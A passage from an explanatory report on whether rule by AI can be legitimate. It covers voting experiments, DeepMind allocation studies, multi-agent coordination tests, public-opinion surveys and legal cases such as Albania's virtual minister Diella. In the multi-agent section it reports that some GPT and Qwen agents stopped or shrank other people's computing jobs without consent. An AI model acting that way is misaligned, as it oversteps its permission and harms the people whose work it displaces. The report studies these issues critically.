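The researchers also report a smaller effect of participation for its own sake. Part of their evidence is that the differences in payment between the rules stayed exactly the same when they accounted for whether people liked the likely winners. But each participant stated a payment under all four rules, so their fixed opinion of the likely winners couldn't have changed the average differences. In a more informative calculation, the researchers predict that even someone who found none of the ten bodies acceptable would pay 4 to 5 units more with a vote than without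 one. The average participant accepted about six, so this is a considerable extrapolation, and the evidence for an independent effect is rather weak.

Unlike the study at Brown, this one did not hold the result constant. The imposed arrangement could send money to the army, while a vote was likely to send it to the hospital. If an outsider had chosen the hospital for them, participants might have paid nearly as much as they did after voting for it. Likewise, farmers might accept an imposed controller if it gave them the rations they would have voted for.

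### Rules designed or drafted by AI

In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI could design a rule that people would vote for. In each game, four players started with unequal sums and decided how much to invest in a common fund, which grew before a rule divided it among them. The researchers trained simulated players to behave and vote like people, then trained an AI to find a rule the simulated players would vote for. New human players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted between them.

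The AI's rule won majorities against several standard alternatives, including equal shares and shares in proportion to what each player had invested. Its payouts depended on how much players gave relative to what they had, so a poor player who gave nearly everything did well, while a player who gave only a small part of their money got little back. The players chose between rules they had already experienced, which gave them better information than most voters have. However, the researchers acknowledged that a system that maximises votes can learn to please a majority at a minority's expense, and they said their results didn't support letting AI make policy on its own.

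In a later study by Koster and colleagues, an AI directly distributed resources from a shared pool to players. The players decided how much to return to the pool, where it would grow. The AI learned to give generously when the pool was full and, when it was low, to temporarily give less to players who had returned little. This produced a larger and more evenly shared surplus than simpler policies. The researchers then studied the AI's behavior and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand, which performed about as well and was more popular. This suggests that the canal's farmers could use an AI to find a good formula, then vote on a version they can read and run it on much simpler equipment.

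In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues presented the "Habermas Machine", a system that helps groups find statements of shared opinion. People in Britain wrote down their views on a political question in small groups. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. Members criticised the leading draft and the system revised it. Members tended to prefer the system's statements to those written by human mediators, and their groups became less divided. But nobody had to give anything up as a result of endorsing a statement. People can agree on a general principle, such as sending water where it is most needed, and still disagree about how much each farmer should get.

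The models in these experiments are now much less capable than the best ones. They also performed narrow tasks, and people made the final choice. More recent tests have given AI agents much more freedom to act on people's behalf.

### One shared agent or one for each person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving a whole group with separate agents each serving one person. It used five recent models and 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers queuing to have their work included in a software release, urgent patients needing appointments at a full clinic, and friends or colleagues arranging a joint order or booking. People's requests conflicted somewhat, but sensible compromises were possible.

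With Claude Opus 5, the shared agent did better in every setting. In the first two rows of this table, 100 per cent is the best possible result.

| Setting and measure | One shared agent | Separate agents that could exchange messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of the jobs completed | 64% | 30% |
| Software release: value of the work included | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic: urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

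In the fourth setting, the shared agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Some of these requests, such as one to eat early because of a medication schedule, concerned safety.

The agents often failed for reasons that had little to do with conflicting interests. On the computing budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. In the joint orders, the agent that completed the purchase had nearly always been sent the special request, but it often bought before the message appeared in its context. Some agents also acted against one another, with the GPT and Qwen models stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

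These results are evidence against the hope that people could cooperate easily if each had a capable agent. They are weaker evidence against Krier's proposal that personal agents bargain on people's behalf, because the agents tested had no prices, contracts or property rights to bargain with. An agent that wanted more of the computing budget could ask for it or take it, but couldn't pay another person to wait.

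Paliskara and colleagues also added a lead agent to the separate Claude agents on the computing budget, which bears more directly on whether anyone has to impose a controller. One version of the lead had sole control over the jobs, and another could only give advice. Groups of every size did better with either version than without a lead. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, both versions beat the single shared agent in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of sixteen. An adviser that couldn't stop anything was therefore enough in the smaller groups. Ten farmers, each with their own agent, might need only a shared agent that recommended a schedule.

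Better instructions also worked in the clinic. When the researchers told every agent to book an urgent patient the same day, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call, success with separate Opus 5 agents rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above the shared agent's 84. The researchers also reran joint orders that had failed. When the software blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of the Opus 5 reruns succeeded, compared with 46 per cent without the block. The block is a very mild technological restraint, because the agent can still buy anything after reading the messages.

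Agents can sometimes coordinate with even less help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that all saw the same record. When the researchers gave each agent in a group a different number, groups using the model Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs, compared with 6 when they had no number and about 5 when they all had the same one. Gemini improved similarly, but Haiku made the same choice every time. The different numbers probably helped because agents with identical information tend to make identical choices. The fishers of Alanya solved a similar problem by drawing lots, and neither they nor the agents needed a controller.

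*Worse Together* had no human participants and scored most outcomes for the group as a whole. A shared agent can raise the total by dropping one person's job, and that person may object. Whoever tells the agent to rank jobs by value has to decide whose work is worth more. The farmers would face the same choice between orchards and hay, so a better total would not settle whether they should accept the shared agent or who should instruct it.

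### From a group of four to a state

Dal Bó and colleagues think their findings may help to explain behaviour in villages, firms and academic departments, but say it isn't clear how far they apply to states. One reason for doubt is that, with only four voters, each student's vote in the experiment could turn a defeat into a tie, or a tie into a victory, unless the other three all agreed. Given how the students voted, a vote would make such a difference about three times in four. In a national election, as Engel notes, an individual voter almost never decides the result and can't really verify that their vote had any influence. If people comply because they feel they made the rule, the effect could be much weaker in a country of 50 million.

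Some evidence comes from larger populations. *Voice and Punishment* reports an online experiment in 50 countries in which people said they were more willing to pay tax after telling their government how they wanted it to spend the money. The experiment measured attitudes, so it doesn't show that anyone would pay more. Engel and colleagues also cite research in which tax compliance was associated with democracy only where democracy was well established. In another study they cite, Chinese taxpayers became less willing to comply after learning that local representatives had become more responsive, perhaps because this reminded them how limited the responsiveness still was. A water agency that invited the farmers to an annual consultation and then ignored them might therefore do worse than one that never consulted them.

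Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. The Brown students earned about $25 for little more than half an hour, and a bad rule could cost them at most a few dollars. A farmer who expects to lose an orchard might break a rule even after voting for it. But people might also resent an imposed rule far more when it governs their livelihood for years than when it lasts for ten rounds.

The participants had also volunteered. Even the fine the computer imposed was part of a game the students had agreed to play and could have left, whereas most people never agreed to live under their state and can't easily leave it. These experiments therefore compare a chosen rule with one imposed on people who had already agreed to take part. Researchers could hardly avoid this, since it would be unethical to rule people against their will to see how they responded.

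An increase in compliance also can't show that the rule-maker has a right to rule. The students at Brown learned whether their votes had counted only from a message on the screen. If the message had been false, they would probably have cooperated just as readily with a fine they hadn't chosen. A vendor that wanted the farmers to obey its controller could get the same benefit by holding a vote and inventing the result.

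## Surveys and experiments on whether people accept rule by AI

Before installing the controller, the water agency could ask the farmers whether they would accept it. Researchers have asked thousands of people similar questions, mostly about AI in government. The answers measure perceived legitimacy, and they depend a good deal on how the questions are worded and whom people compare the AI with.

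### How researchers measure perceived legitimacy

The simplest method is to ask people whether a decision was fair, whether they trust whoever made it, or whether they would comply. But people answering a general question about AI may picture different systems. Researchers therefore often use vignettes, which are short descriptions that are identical except for chosen details, such as whether an official or a computer made the decision. If only the decision-maker varies and people receive the versions at random, any difference in average ratings is due to the decision-maker or to chance.

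Many researchers also divide perceived legitimacy into three parts. Input legitimacy concerns whether people had a say, throughput legitimacy concerns the decision process, including how open and accountable it was, and output legitimacy concerns the results. Farmers might rate a controller low on input because nobody consulted them, but high on output because their crops survived. Engel explains that political scientists developed the idea of output legitimacy for the European Union, whose defenders could point to successes such as the common market when critics said voters had too little control.

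### Politicians, an AI or both

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, applied all three measures to the EU's annual budget. In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel read a short text about the budget and saw the same chart of how it was divided. The text's last paragraph described one of three procedures: EU politicians decided alone, an AI decided alone, or an AI made proposals that politicians then passed.

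Participants rated statements from 1 to 5. One statement about input legitimacy was "People like me could influence the decision-making process". For throughput legitimacy, they rated whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output legitimacy, they rated whether the process could achieve the EU's goals and whether they accepted the decision.

Politicians scored only 1.9 for input legitimacy, but the AI alone scored about half a point lower and the combination of the two about a quarter of a point lower. On throughput legitimacy and acceptance of the decision, the AI alone scored about a third of a point below politicians, while the combination scored about the same as politicians.

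Starke and Lünich expected people to rate the AI above politicians on output. Instead, participants thought it slightly less likely to achieve the EU's goals (3.15 against 3.37), although the budget was the same. This may be rational, because a process that produces a good budget one year could produce a bad one the next. But it means a government can't count on good decisions to win acceptance for an AI. The participants were unpaid volunteers, better educated than the public, and they answered before chatbots were common.

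### Important decisions and human overseers

In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Waldman and Martin recruited Americans online, 294 to rate decisions by a computer program and 305 to rate decisions by people. Each participant read 30 vignettes that varied several details at once, and used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate".

| Decisions by a computer program | Average rating |
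|---|---|
| Which potholes to fix | 1.9 |
| Where police patrol | −5.5 |
| How to divide school funds | −7.8 |
| Which health services patients receive | −11.3 |
| Which prisoners get parole | −13.5 |
| 10 per cent of decisions wrong | 17.7 |
| 50 per cent of decisions wrong | −25.6 |
| No notice to citizens and no overseer | −26.4 |
| Notice to citizens | −3.9 |
| A human overseer | 8.9 |

Decisions by people averaged −8.7. Most of these averages are negative partly because the vignettes gave both people and programs error rates of 10 to 50 per cent. No participant rated both the officials and the program.

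Adding an overseer raised the rating for parole by 19 points compared with notice alone, but raised the rating for potholes by only about 2. With an overseer, the importance of the decision no longer made a significant difference. Participants read only that the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision, not whether this person could reverse anything, and the error rates were the same with or without an overseer. So an official who approved every recommendation without reading it might reassure the public just as well.

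For each additional 10 percentage points of error, the program lost 10.8 points and human officials lost 14.8. This seems to conflict with "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make even a minor mistake. This may be because reading that a fifth of decisions are wrong bothers people less than watching one go wrong. If so, surveys taken before a system is installed may overstate how forgiving people will be.

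### Parliaments, courts, welfare and policing

More recently, researchers have asked about particular institutions. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) analysed answers from 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan, whom they surveyed in November 2024. Participants rated two uses of AI in politics from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely").

| Statement | Britain | Japan |
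|---|---|---|
| "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British participants gave the second statement the lowest rating. The wording may have contributed, because the first statement includes a promised benefit, better decisions, while the second includes none and mentions robots. But the gap between the two statements' ratings was much smaller in Japan, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole British result. British graduates were more favourable than non-graduates to AI that helps MPs and less favourable to AI that replaces them.

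Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in Britain vignettes about tax, welfare benefits and bail. Some described a service run by people, and others described an efficient AI service. A third group of vignettes drew attention to a problem with the AI: people couldn't understand its decisions, the government couldn't easily stop relying on it, or there was no clear way to challenge it.

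Reading about an efficient AI raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control. When the vignette drew attention to a problem, both fell sharply, whether the subject was tax, welfare or bail. A survey measuring only trust would have missed the loss of control caused by the efficient AI. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains encourage a government to depend on AI until the public notices what it has lost. The experiment doesn't show this happening, since it measured reactions to descriptions rather than following people over time as a real system spread.

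Acceptance also depends on the purpose of the decision. Raviv (2025), in *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, reports experiments in a national American survey on policing, sentencing and welfare, in which people were more willing to accept algorithms in decisions designed to assist. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) reports that acceptance in courts is high for technical tasks, where people can verify the results. Parole had the lowest rating in Waldman and Martin's experiment. People therefore seem least willing to accept AI where it could take away someone's liberty, which is also where its operators most need a right to use it.

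### Why the results conflict

Some polls make AI look much more popular. In 2019, IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries. Quartz's *Could AI make better policy than politicians?* reported that a quarter would rather have AI than politicians guide decisions about how their country is governed. But Starke and Lünich quote the pollsters as saying 25 per cent were "somewhat or totally in favor" of letting an AI make important decisions about running the country. Someone could be somewhat in favour of that and still prefer politicians.

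The pollsters thought the result probably reflected distrust of politicians, but Pickering and colleagues found little sign of this. In both countries, people who trusted the government more were slightly more likely to support AI that helps MPs. In Japan they were also more likely to support AI that replaces politicians, while in Britain trust made no significant difference to support for replacement. This makes some sense, because people who distrust their MPs have little reason to give them better tools and may also distrust whatever system the government would choose to replace them.

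People's answers also depend on which human the AI is compared with. In Starke and Lünich's experiment, the alternative was the EU's politicians. Each participant read about only one procedure, and those who read about the politicians gave higher ratings than those who read about the AI, despite a very low score for input. By contrast, CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government and Social Media* (2026) reports a 2026 poll in which almost 40 per cent said an AI would weigh their interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life, while about 31 per cent chose a person. Respondents could have pictured very different people, such as a patient judge or a careless clerk. A poll for the canal should therefore name the alternative, such as the present steward, and describe how well the steward has done.

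People's answers also depend on whether they can overrule the system. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent approved of giving AI 25 per cent of the weight in decisions and politicians the other 75. Under that arrangement, politicians can always outvote the AI if they agree. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked people around the world about AI in democracy, they preferred AI that explains and summarises to AI that decides for them.

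People may also call a process fair because they like the result. In Engel's tax experiment, participants wanted a vote mainly to influence where the money went. A harder test is whether people accept decisions that go against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested this with 181 people, all of whom encountered decisions they had opposed. An AI interviewer had collected personal experiences related to the policies. Exploring a display of these experiences, alongside predicted support for each policy, raised perceived legitimacy and trust.

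The AI in that experiment collected experiences but didn't decide anything. The display may have helped people understand their opponents, which is valuable. But it raised perceived legitimacy without changing the decision, so a government could use a similar display to make an unfair decision easier to accept.

Most of these studies concern imaginary systems, and people might answer differently after working under a real one. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested this with more than 1,500 workers, who received tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss". Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to their views on AI in government, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). Factual information about the technology changed those views significantly. This makes it less likely that familiarity alone will win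 people over, although working for an AI boss is quite different from being subject to an AI's government decisions, such as a refusal of parole.

### Whether people obey an AI

People's stated views on AI may be poor predictors of their behaviour. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* contrasts the 60 per cent who approved of giving AI some weight with a 2022 election in which a candidate called AI Mayor received only 516 votes. This comparison is weak because voters could like AI advising politicians and still not want it as mayor.

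In *AI versus humans as authority figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) measured obedience directly. In December 2025, 977 Americans each saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which happened after 12 seconds, so obeying cost them at least $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

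Half the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half learned that another user of the recruitment website had. They felt much less close to ChatGPT than to the other user, but obeyed the two at almost the same rate (64.3 per cent for ChatGPT and 63.9 per cent for the other user).

This experiment is better evidence that people will comply than a survey answer, because obeying cost the participants money. But the human rule-setter was a stranger with no official position, so the result doesn't show that people would obey an AI as readily as a judge. The participants may also have been obeying the researchers, who put the rule on the screen. In similar experiments where researchers set the rule themselves, about 50 to 65 per cent of people obeyed. Suri and colleagues suggest that the source of a rule might matter more if the rule had moral consequences or if participants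 could vote on who set it.

People may be less honest when a machine checks on them. Mutzner, Oberhauser and colleagues (2023), in *Evading the algorithm*, found more tax evasion and rule-breaking when people dealt with a computer than with another person. This is compatible with the coin experiment, where nobody had to report anything, because people may follow an AI's rule as readily as a stranger's but feel less guilty about lying to a machine. If farmers had to report their own water use, they might send more false reports to the controller than to a steward they knew.

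### What acceptance can establish

Acceptance helps to show whether a system would be stable, because people who think a system is fair are less likely to evade it or campaign to remove it. But the results of Wuttke and colleagues suggest that this support can be fragile, so a government would need to ask people again whether they accept the system after they learned about its faults.

Surveys can also provide evidence about whether people consent, though they are better at showing that people don't. If nearly four in five people reject a system outright, its operator can hardly claim that they have tacitly agreed to it. If most people approve of a system in a poll, the operator may have a reason to ask for their actual consent, giving them enough information and a real chance to refuse.

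Acceptance can't establish a right to rule. Nearly two-thirds of participants in the coin experiment obeyed a pointless rule from a stranger who had no right to command them. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is making a claim about the practice, not about what other people believe. A poll showing that most people approve wouldn't refute that claim.

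Approval may also come mainly from people with little to fear from AI decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 survey covering 142 countries, in which enthusiasm for AI decision-making was highest among business and government executives, at 47 per cent, compared with 35 per cent among manufacturing and service workers. Executives are more likely than these workers to run such systems and less likely to be subject to them. If nine out of ten farmers approved of the controller but the tenth complained that it made most of its mistakes on the tenth farm, the agency would still need to check the valve.

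## Legal cases on giving a machine an office, a vote or a ruling to make

If the farmers called the controller their water minister, the title alone wouldn't give it a right to shut anyone's valve. They would still need to know who gave it that power, whether that person was entitled to give it, and who could take it away. In Albania these questions reached the Constitutional Court after the government gave an AI system a minister's title.

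### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister, Edi Rama, announced that his new Cabinet would include Diella, an AI assistant that appears on screen as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes its role as overseeing public tenders and assessing each bid independently and objectively. Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Channels TV's *Experts Question Albania's AI-Generated Minister* reports that corruption in government contracts was a major obstacle to Albania joining the European Union.

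President Bajram Begaj mentioned Diella in two decrees, one dated 12 September appointing Rama as prime minister and one dated 15 September appointing the Council of Ministers. When parliament met on 18 September, Rama gave Diella part of his speaking time. He explained that the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities, according to *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

Opposition members banged on their desks during the 25-minute session and boycotted the vote on the Cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament (Fortune, 2025). Approving a government's programme does not enact a law that lets software award contracts, so the vote did not clearly give Diella any power.

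### What Diella did in its first year

Diella was already helping people use e-Albania, the Albanian government's website for public services, and by September 2025 it had helped with about a million inquiries and documents. Albania's National Agency for Information Society had developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*).

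The plans for procurement were much larger. In 2025 Rama said that 95 per cent of the process would use AI and that he expected the system to be fully operational by the end of 2026, Tirfax News reported. But at a later press conference, published by the Albanian Government, he said the country was only then ready to start building it. Experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, which the World Bank had approved. In July 2026, nearly a year after the announcement, the software meant to judge the bids did not yet exist. That month, Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026) gave 2027 as the date of the first test and 2028 as the earliest date for possible use.

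The design also leaves Diella with less power than a minister would have. It would gather companies' records from more than 40 public registries, so officials could no longer tamper with the paperwork, and it would help draft specifications and evaluate offers. But in a speech marking 30 years of public procurement, also published by the Albanian Government, Rama said the "competent commission" would continue to make the final decision. Every step would be open to audit, and anyone with an objection could have the whole process reviewed by hand.

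This formally makes Diella an adviser, but the commission's independence would depend on how much its members could find out for themselves. Rama also said that a very high percentage of the work would no longer involve people. If Diella has collected the records, checked them and scored the bids, a commission member who suspects a mistake may have to redo much of that work to prove it. British immigration officials face a milder version of this problem when they reject one of IPIC's recommendations. A manual review would help only companies that knew enough about why their scores were low to object.

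### The corruption allegations

Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (January 2026) called Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle money. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that by the anniversary of Diella's appointment, investigators were looking into an alleged scheme to rig tenders at the agency that had developed it.

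The investigation of the agency bears on who would control the new procurement system. It isn't evidence that Diella rigged anything, and the system had not been built when the investigation began to make headlines. But someone who wanted a particular company to win could write a specification that only that company met, or change how much weight the scoring gave to price. Diella would then apply the corrupt rule consistently to every bidder.

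Rama said that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had raised the possibility that people could manipulate the algorithms, and he answered that every step would leave a trace. This is a reasonable answer only if somebody independent of the government reads the records and can act on them. DW reported a call for Albania to invest in institutions that oversee AI as well as in AI itself. Rama has since said that the agency is no longer a single structure and will work alongside a new company, Albanian Digital Solutions. The state will own the whole company, so this change alone wouldn't put the software beyond the government's control.

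A separate lawsuit concerns the actor Anila Bisha, who says she never consented to the government's use of her face and voice for the virtual minister (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). Bisha could win without affecting Diella's powers, because an avatar with a different face could do the same work.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the two decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the Constitution or any law. In their view, this interfered with the powers of other institutions and bypassed the guarantees that apply when a minister is appointed.

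The court considered the case from the documents in May 2026 and rejected the request by a majority on 8 October. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) prints the court's statement in full. The judges noted that they had never ruled on AI before. They said that using AI can't change the constitutional and legal arrangements for exercising public power, or for responsibility and accountability, and that a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. They derived this from the rule of law and the principle of legality, which broadly requires officials to have a legal basis for what they do.

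The deputies still lost because their request didn't fit any of the three kinds of case the court considered.

| Kind of case | Why the court would not decide it |
|---|---|
| Whether a general rule is compatible with the Constitution | The provisions had a legal effect only on the prime minister. They laid down no general rule and created no new powers or structures. |
| A dispute between institutions over their powers | The deputies were not a party to any such dispute, and it did not directly affect them. |
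| Whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, or was properly appointed to it | Diella is not a constitutional office-holder, whatever the decrees call it. |

The court published its full reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described the virtual minister as an AI program with no physical form, legal capacity or rights. The rules on who may become a minister therefore don't apply to it. It isn't a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility. The court regarded it as a tool for processing data in public procurement.

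The decrees remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) explains.

### How much the ruling settled

The court's general statement about AI and public power carries less weight than its other reasons, because the court could have rejected the deputies' case without it and the statement annulled nothing. Lawyers will no doubt quote it in later cases, but the court has not yet had to apply it to a decision that somebody wanted to overturn.

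The finding that Diella is not a minister matters more, because it is one reason the request failed. If the decrees had created a real minister, the court would have had an appointment to review. On the majority's reading, Begaj and Rama did not give a machine any public power. The prime minister is responsible for a piece of software, and the same people as before have the power to award contracts.

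The deputies complained that the president had appointed something that could not be a minister. The court said it could not review the appointment for much the same reason, that the thing appointed was not a minister. This is defensible, since no one loses anything through an appointment with no legal effect. But the title remains in an official decree, where it can still mislead people. A builder who has lost a contract may believe that a minister judged the bid and that there is no point in contesting the decision.

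Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented, saying that the court should have struck down the provisions as incompatible with the Constitution. They must therefore have thought that the court could review the decrees, although the majority found no general rule, dispute or office-holder. Their approach would have removed the title before anyone relied on it. Under the majority's approach, a challenge will probably have to wait until Diella's work affects somebody's contract.

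Such a challenge could raise the question of how much a commission must check Diella's recommendations, which the court left open in its statement. Suppose a commission approves all 500 recommendations in a year without changing one. It has kept its legal power, and the tool has not formally replaced it, but its members may not have really exercised that power. An Albanian court could look past the formal arrangement, as the Court of Justice of the European Union did in the SCHUFA case, particularly as Albania is trying to align its law with the EU's.

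It is also unclear whether parliament could pass a law allowing software to award small contracts by itself. The deputies complained that the decrees had no basis in law, and such a statute would supply one. But the court referred to the constitutional order as well as the legal one, and it said that AI can't change who is responsible, so parliament might have to name an official who answered for each award. The decision therefore doesn't firmly support the claim that Albania's Constitution forbids all decisions by machines.

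Even a clear ruling would have settled only who has legal power. If the court had found a valid legal basis for Diella's title, Lazar could still have asked whether citizens could find out how Diella scored the bids, and Hershovitz could still have asked whether citizens had any part in deciding.

### After the ruling

At the end of October there were signs that the government might return Diella to its original job. On 31 October, Rama presented new features for the "virtual assistant" on e-Albania, according to *Risitë e Diellës në e-Albania, Rama prezanton shërbimet e reja digjitale* (2026). The same day, Gëllçi (2026) welcomed good news from the prime minister's office in *Kryeministri po e kupton çfarë është Diella* ("The prime minister is coming to understand what Diella is").

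Any change of course was mostly a change in what Rama called the software. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that on 17 November he presented a new model of centralised procurement in which AI will analyse risk. According to the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026), he said that everything goes through Diella. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, is to join Diella. The presentation included a video message from Diella, and 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) still called Diella the virtual minister.

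The title would be easy to revoke, since it depends on a presidential decree and a prime minister who wants to keep it. The procurement system could be much harder to remove once companies and officials depend on it, so a government that wanted to limit Diella's influence would find it easiest to do so before 2028.

### A reported vote on a board in Kazakhstan

In October 2025, news outlets reported that Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, had given an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board of directors. The fund holds the state's stakes in some of the country's largest companies, so the board's decisions affect many people.

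When a system is reported to "vote", its vote may count toward the decision or only serve as advice. Suppose eight human directors split four to four over whether to sell a railway. If SKAI's vote counts like theirs, the system decides the sale. If the board only records its recommendation beside the directors' votes, the tie remains, and a person has to break it or drop the proposal. Calling both a vote obscures whether the concern is Lazar's, about who governs, or the much more ordinary one of whether the directors are getting good advice.

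Company law can make the same difference that constitutional law made in Albania. In the American state of Delaware, for example, every director of a corporation must be a natural person, so even a unanimous board could not give a seat to a machine. The board could install a voting machine and promise to follow it, but the directors would remain responsible for the result.

Directors also have duties to the company, and they can be removed or sued if they neglect them. SKAI has no money to pay damages and no career to lose. If its vote could decide a sale, someone else would have to answer for that vote, most obviously the directors who relied on it and the officials who put it on the board. Otherwise, four directors could approve a bad sale and blame SKAI for the fifth vote.

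The government of Kazakhstan owns the fund, so it can in principle change the rules or remove the system. That gives it a better claim to have authorised SKAI than an outside vendor could have. But the assets belong to the public, and a Kazakh citizen who objects can act only through that government, so the government's permission doesn't amount to permission from everyone it is supposed to serve.

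### An AI arbitrator that both sides choose

Private arbitration avoids part of this problem. Two companies that disagree about a building contract can ask an arbitrator to decide instead of a judge, and they normally have to accept the result. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers such cases, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that could be decided on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. The AI assesses the claims and drafts an award, then a human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the final decision.

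In a private dispute, the power to decide comes from the people it binds. A builder and a developer arguing over $50,000 could split the money or toss a coin, because it belongs to one or other of them, so they can also let an AI draft the answer. Albania's government doesn't have that freedom with a public contract, because the money belongs to taxpayers and the losing bidders also have rights.

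The parties' agreement also limits the arbitrator's power. It covers one dispute and doesn't bind the building's future tenants, who didn't agree to it. Both parties together can call off the arbitration before the award. One party usually can't withdraw alone, partly because otherwise whoever expected to lose would leave.

Some who sign such an agreement have no real choice, though. If every developer in a city puts the AI arbitrator in its standard contract, a small plumbing firm there can hardly refuse it.

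The human reviewer gives the parties someone to hold responsible, but raises the same doubt as Albania's commission. A reviewer who reads the documents and then the draft can catch a factual mistake, such as who delivered the bricks, while one who reads only the draft will mostly catch mistakes in its reasoning. Parties could ask which kind of review they are paying for.

### When a party did not choose the machine

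In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, filed in April 2025, John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitration award, alleging that the human arbitrator had relied on ChatGPT to decide the case without permission. LaPaglia had brought claims against Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam, and the arbitrator had ruled for Valve that January.

LaPaglia's evidence was indirect. According to the petition, the award mentioned facts that nobody had presented at the hearing, and the arbitrator had told the parties about using ChatGPT to write a short article. LaPaglia's lawyers also reported showing ChatGPT a passage from the award and asking whether an AI had written it. That test is very weak evidence, because language models are poor at recognising AI-written text. The unexplained facts are more serious, but people also make mistakes of this kind, so the errors don't show where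 the facts came from.

LaPaglia's legal argument is stronger than the evidence. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award if the arbitrators "exceeded their powers". Those powers come from the parties' agreement, and LaPaglia argued that an agreement to have a person decide doesn't allow that person to hand the decision to something else. This objection would apply even if ChatGPT had got the award right, just as a patient who has agreed to an operation by one surgeon can complain if another performs it, even if it goes well.

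It is harder to say when an arbitrator's use of software amounts to handing over the decision. Few people would object if an arbitrator used software to correct spelling, and most would object if the arbitrator pasted in the evidence and signed whatever came out. An intermediate case is an arbitrator who asks for a summary of 2,000 pages and decides from the summary. The arbitrator would still make the decision, but mostly from information the software had selected.

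Courts are also a limited safeguard here. The Act lets them set aside awards for a few serious faults, such as corruption or an arbitrator's misconduct, but generally not for an ordinary mistake about the facts. A court can also turn down a petition for lack of jurisdiction, which leaves the question about AI open, as in Albania.

Parties can protect themselves better in advance. If the ten farmers appoint a neighbour to settle disputes about water, they can write down whether the neighbour may consult an AI, for which tasks, and whether the neighbour must tell them about it. They could then object to a forbidden use without guessing from the style of the ruling whether an AI was involved.

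## Court rulings and inquiries on automated detention and debts

A defendant or a student on benefits may learn how an automated system assessed them only when a court or an inquiry makes officials explain it. Neither has an agreement with the judge or the welfare department about whether such a system may be used, whereas two companies can agree in advance whether their arbitrator may consult an AI.

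### A secret score at sentencing

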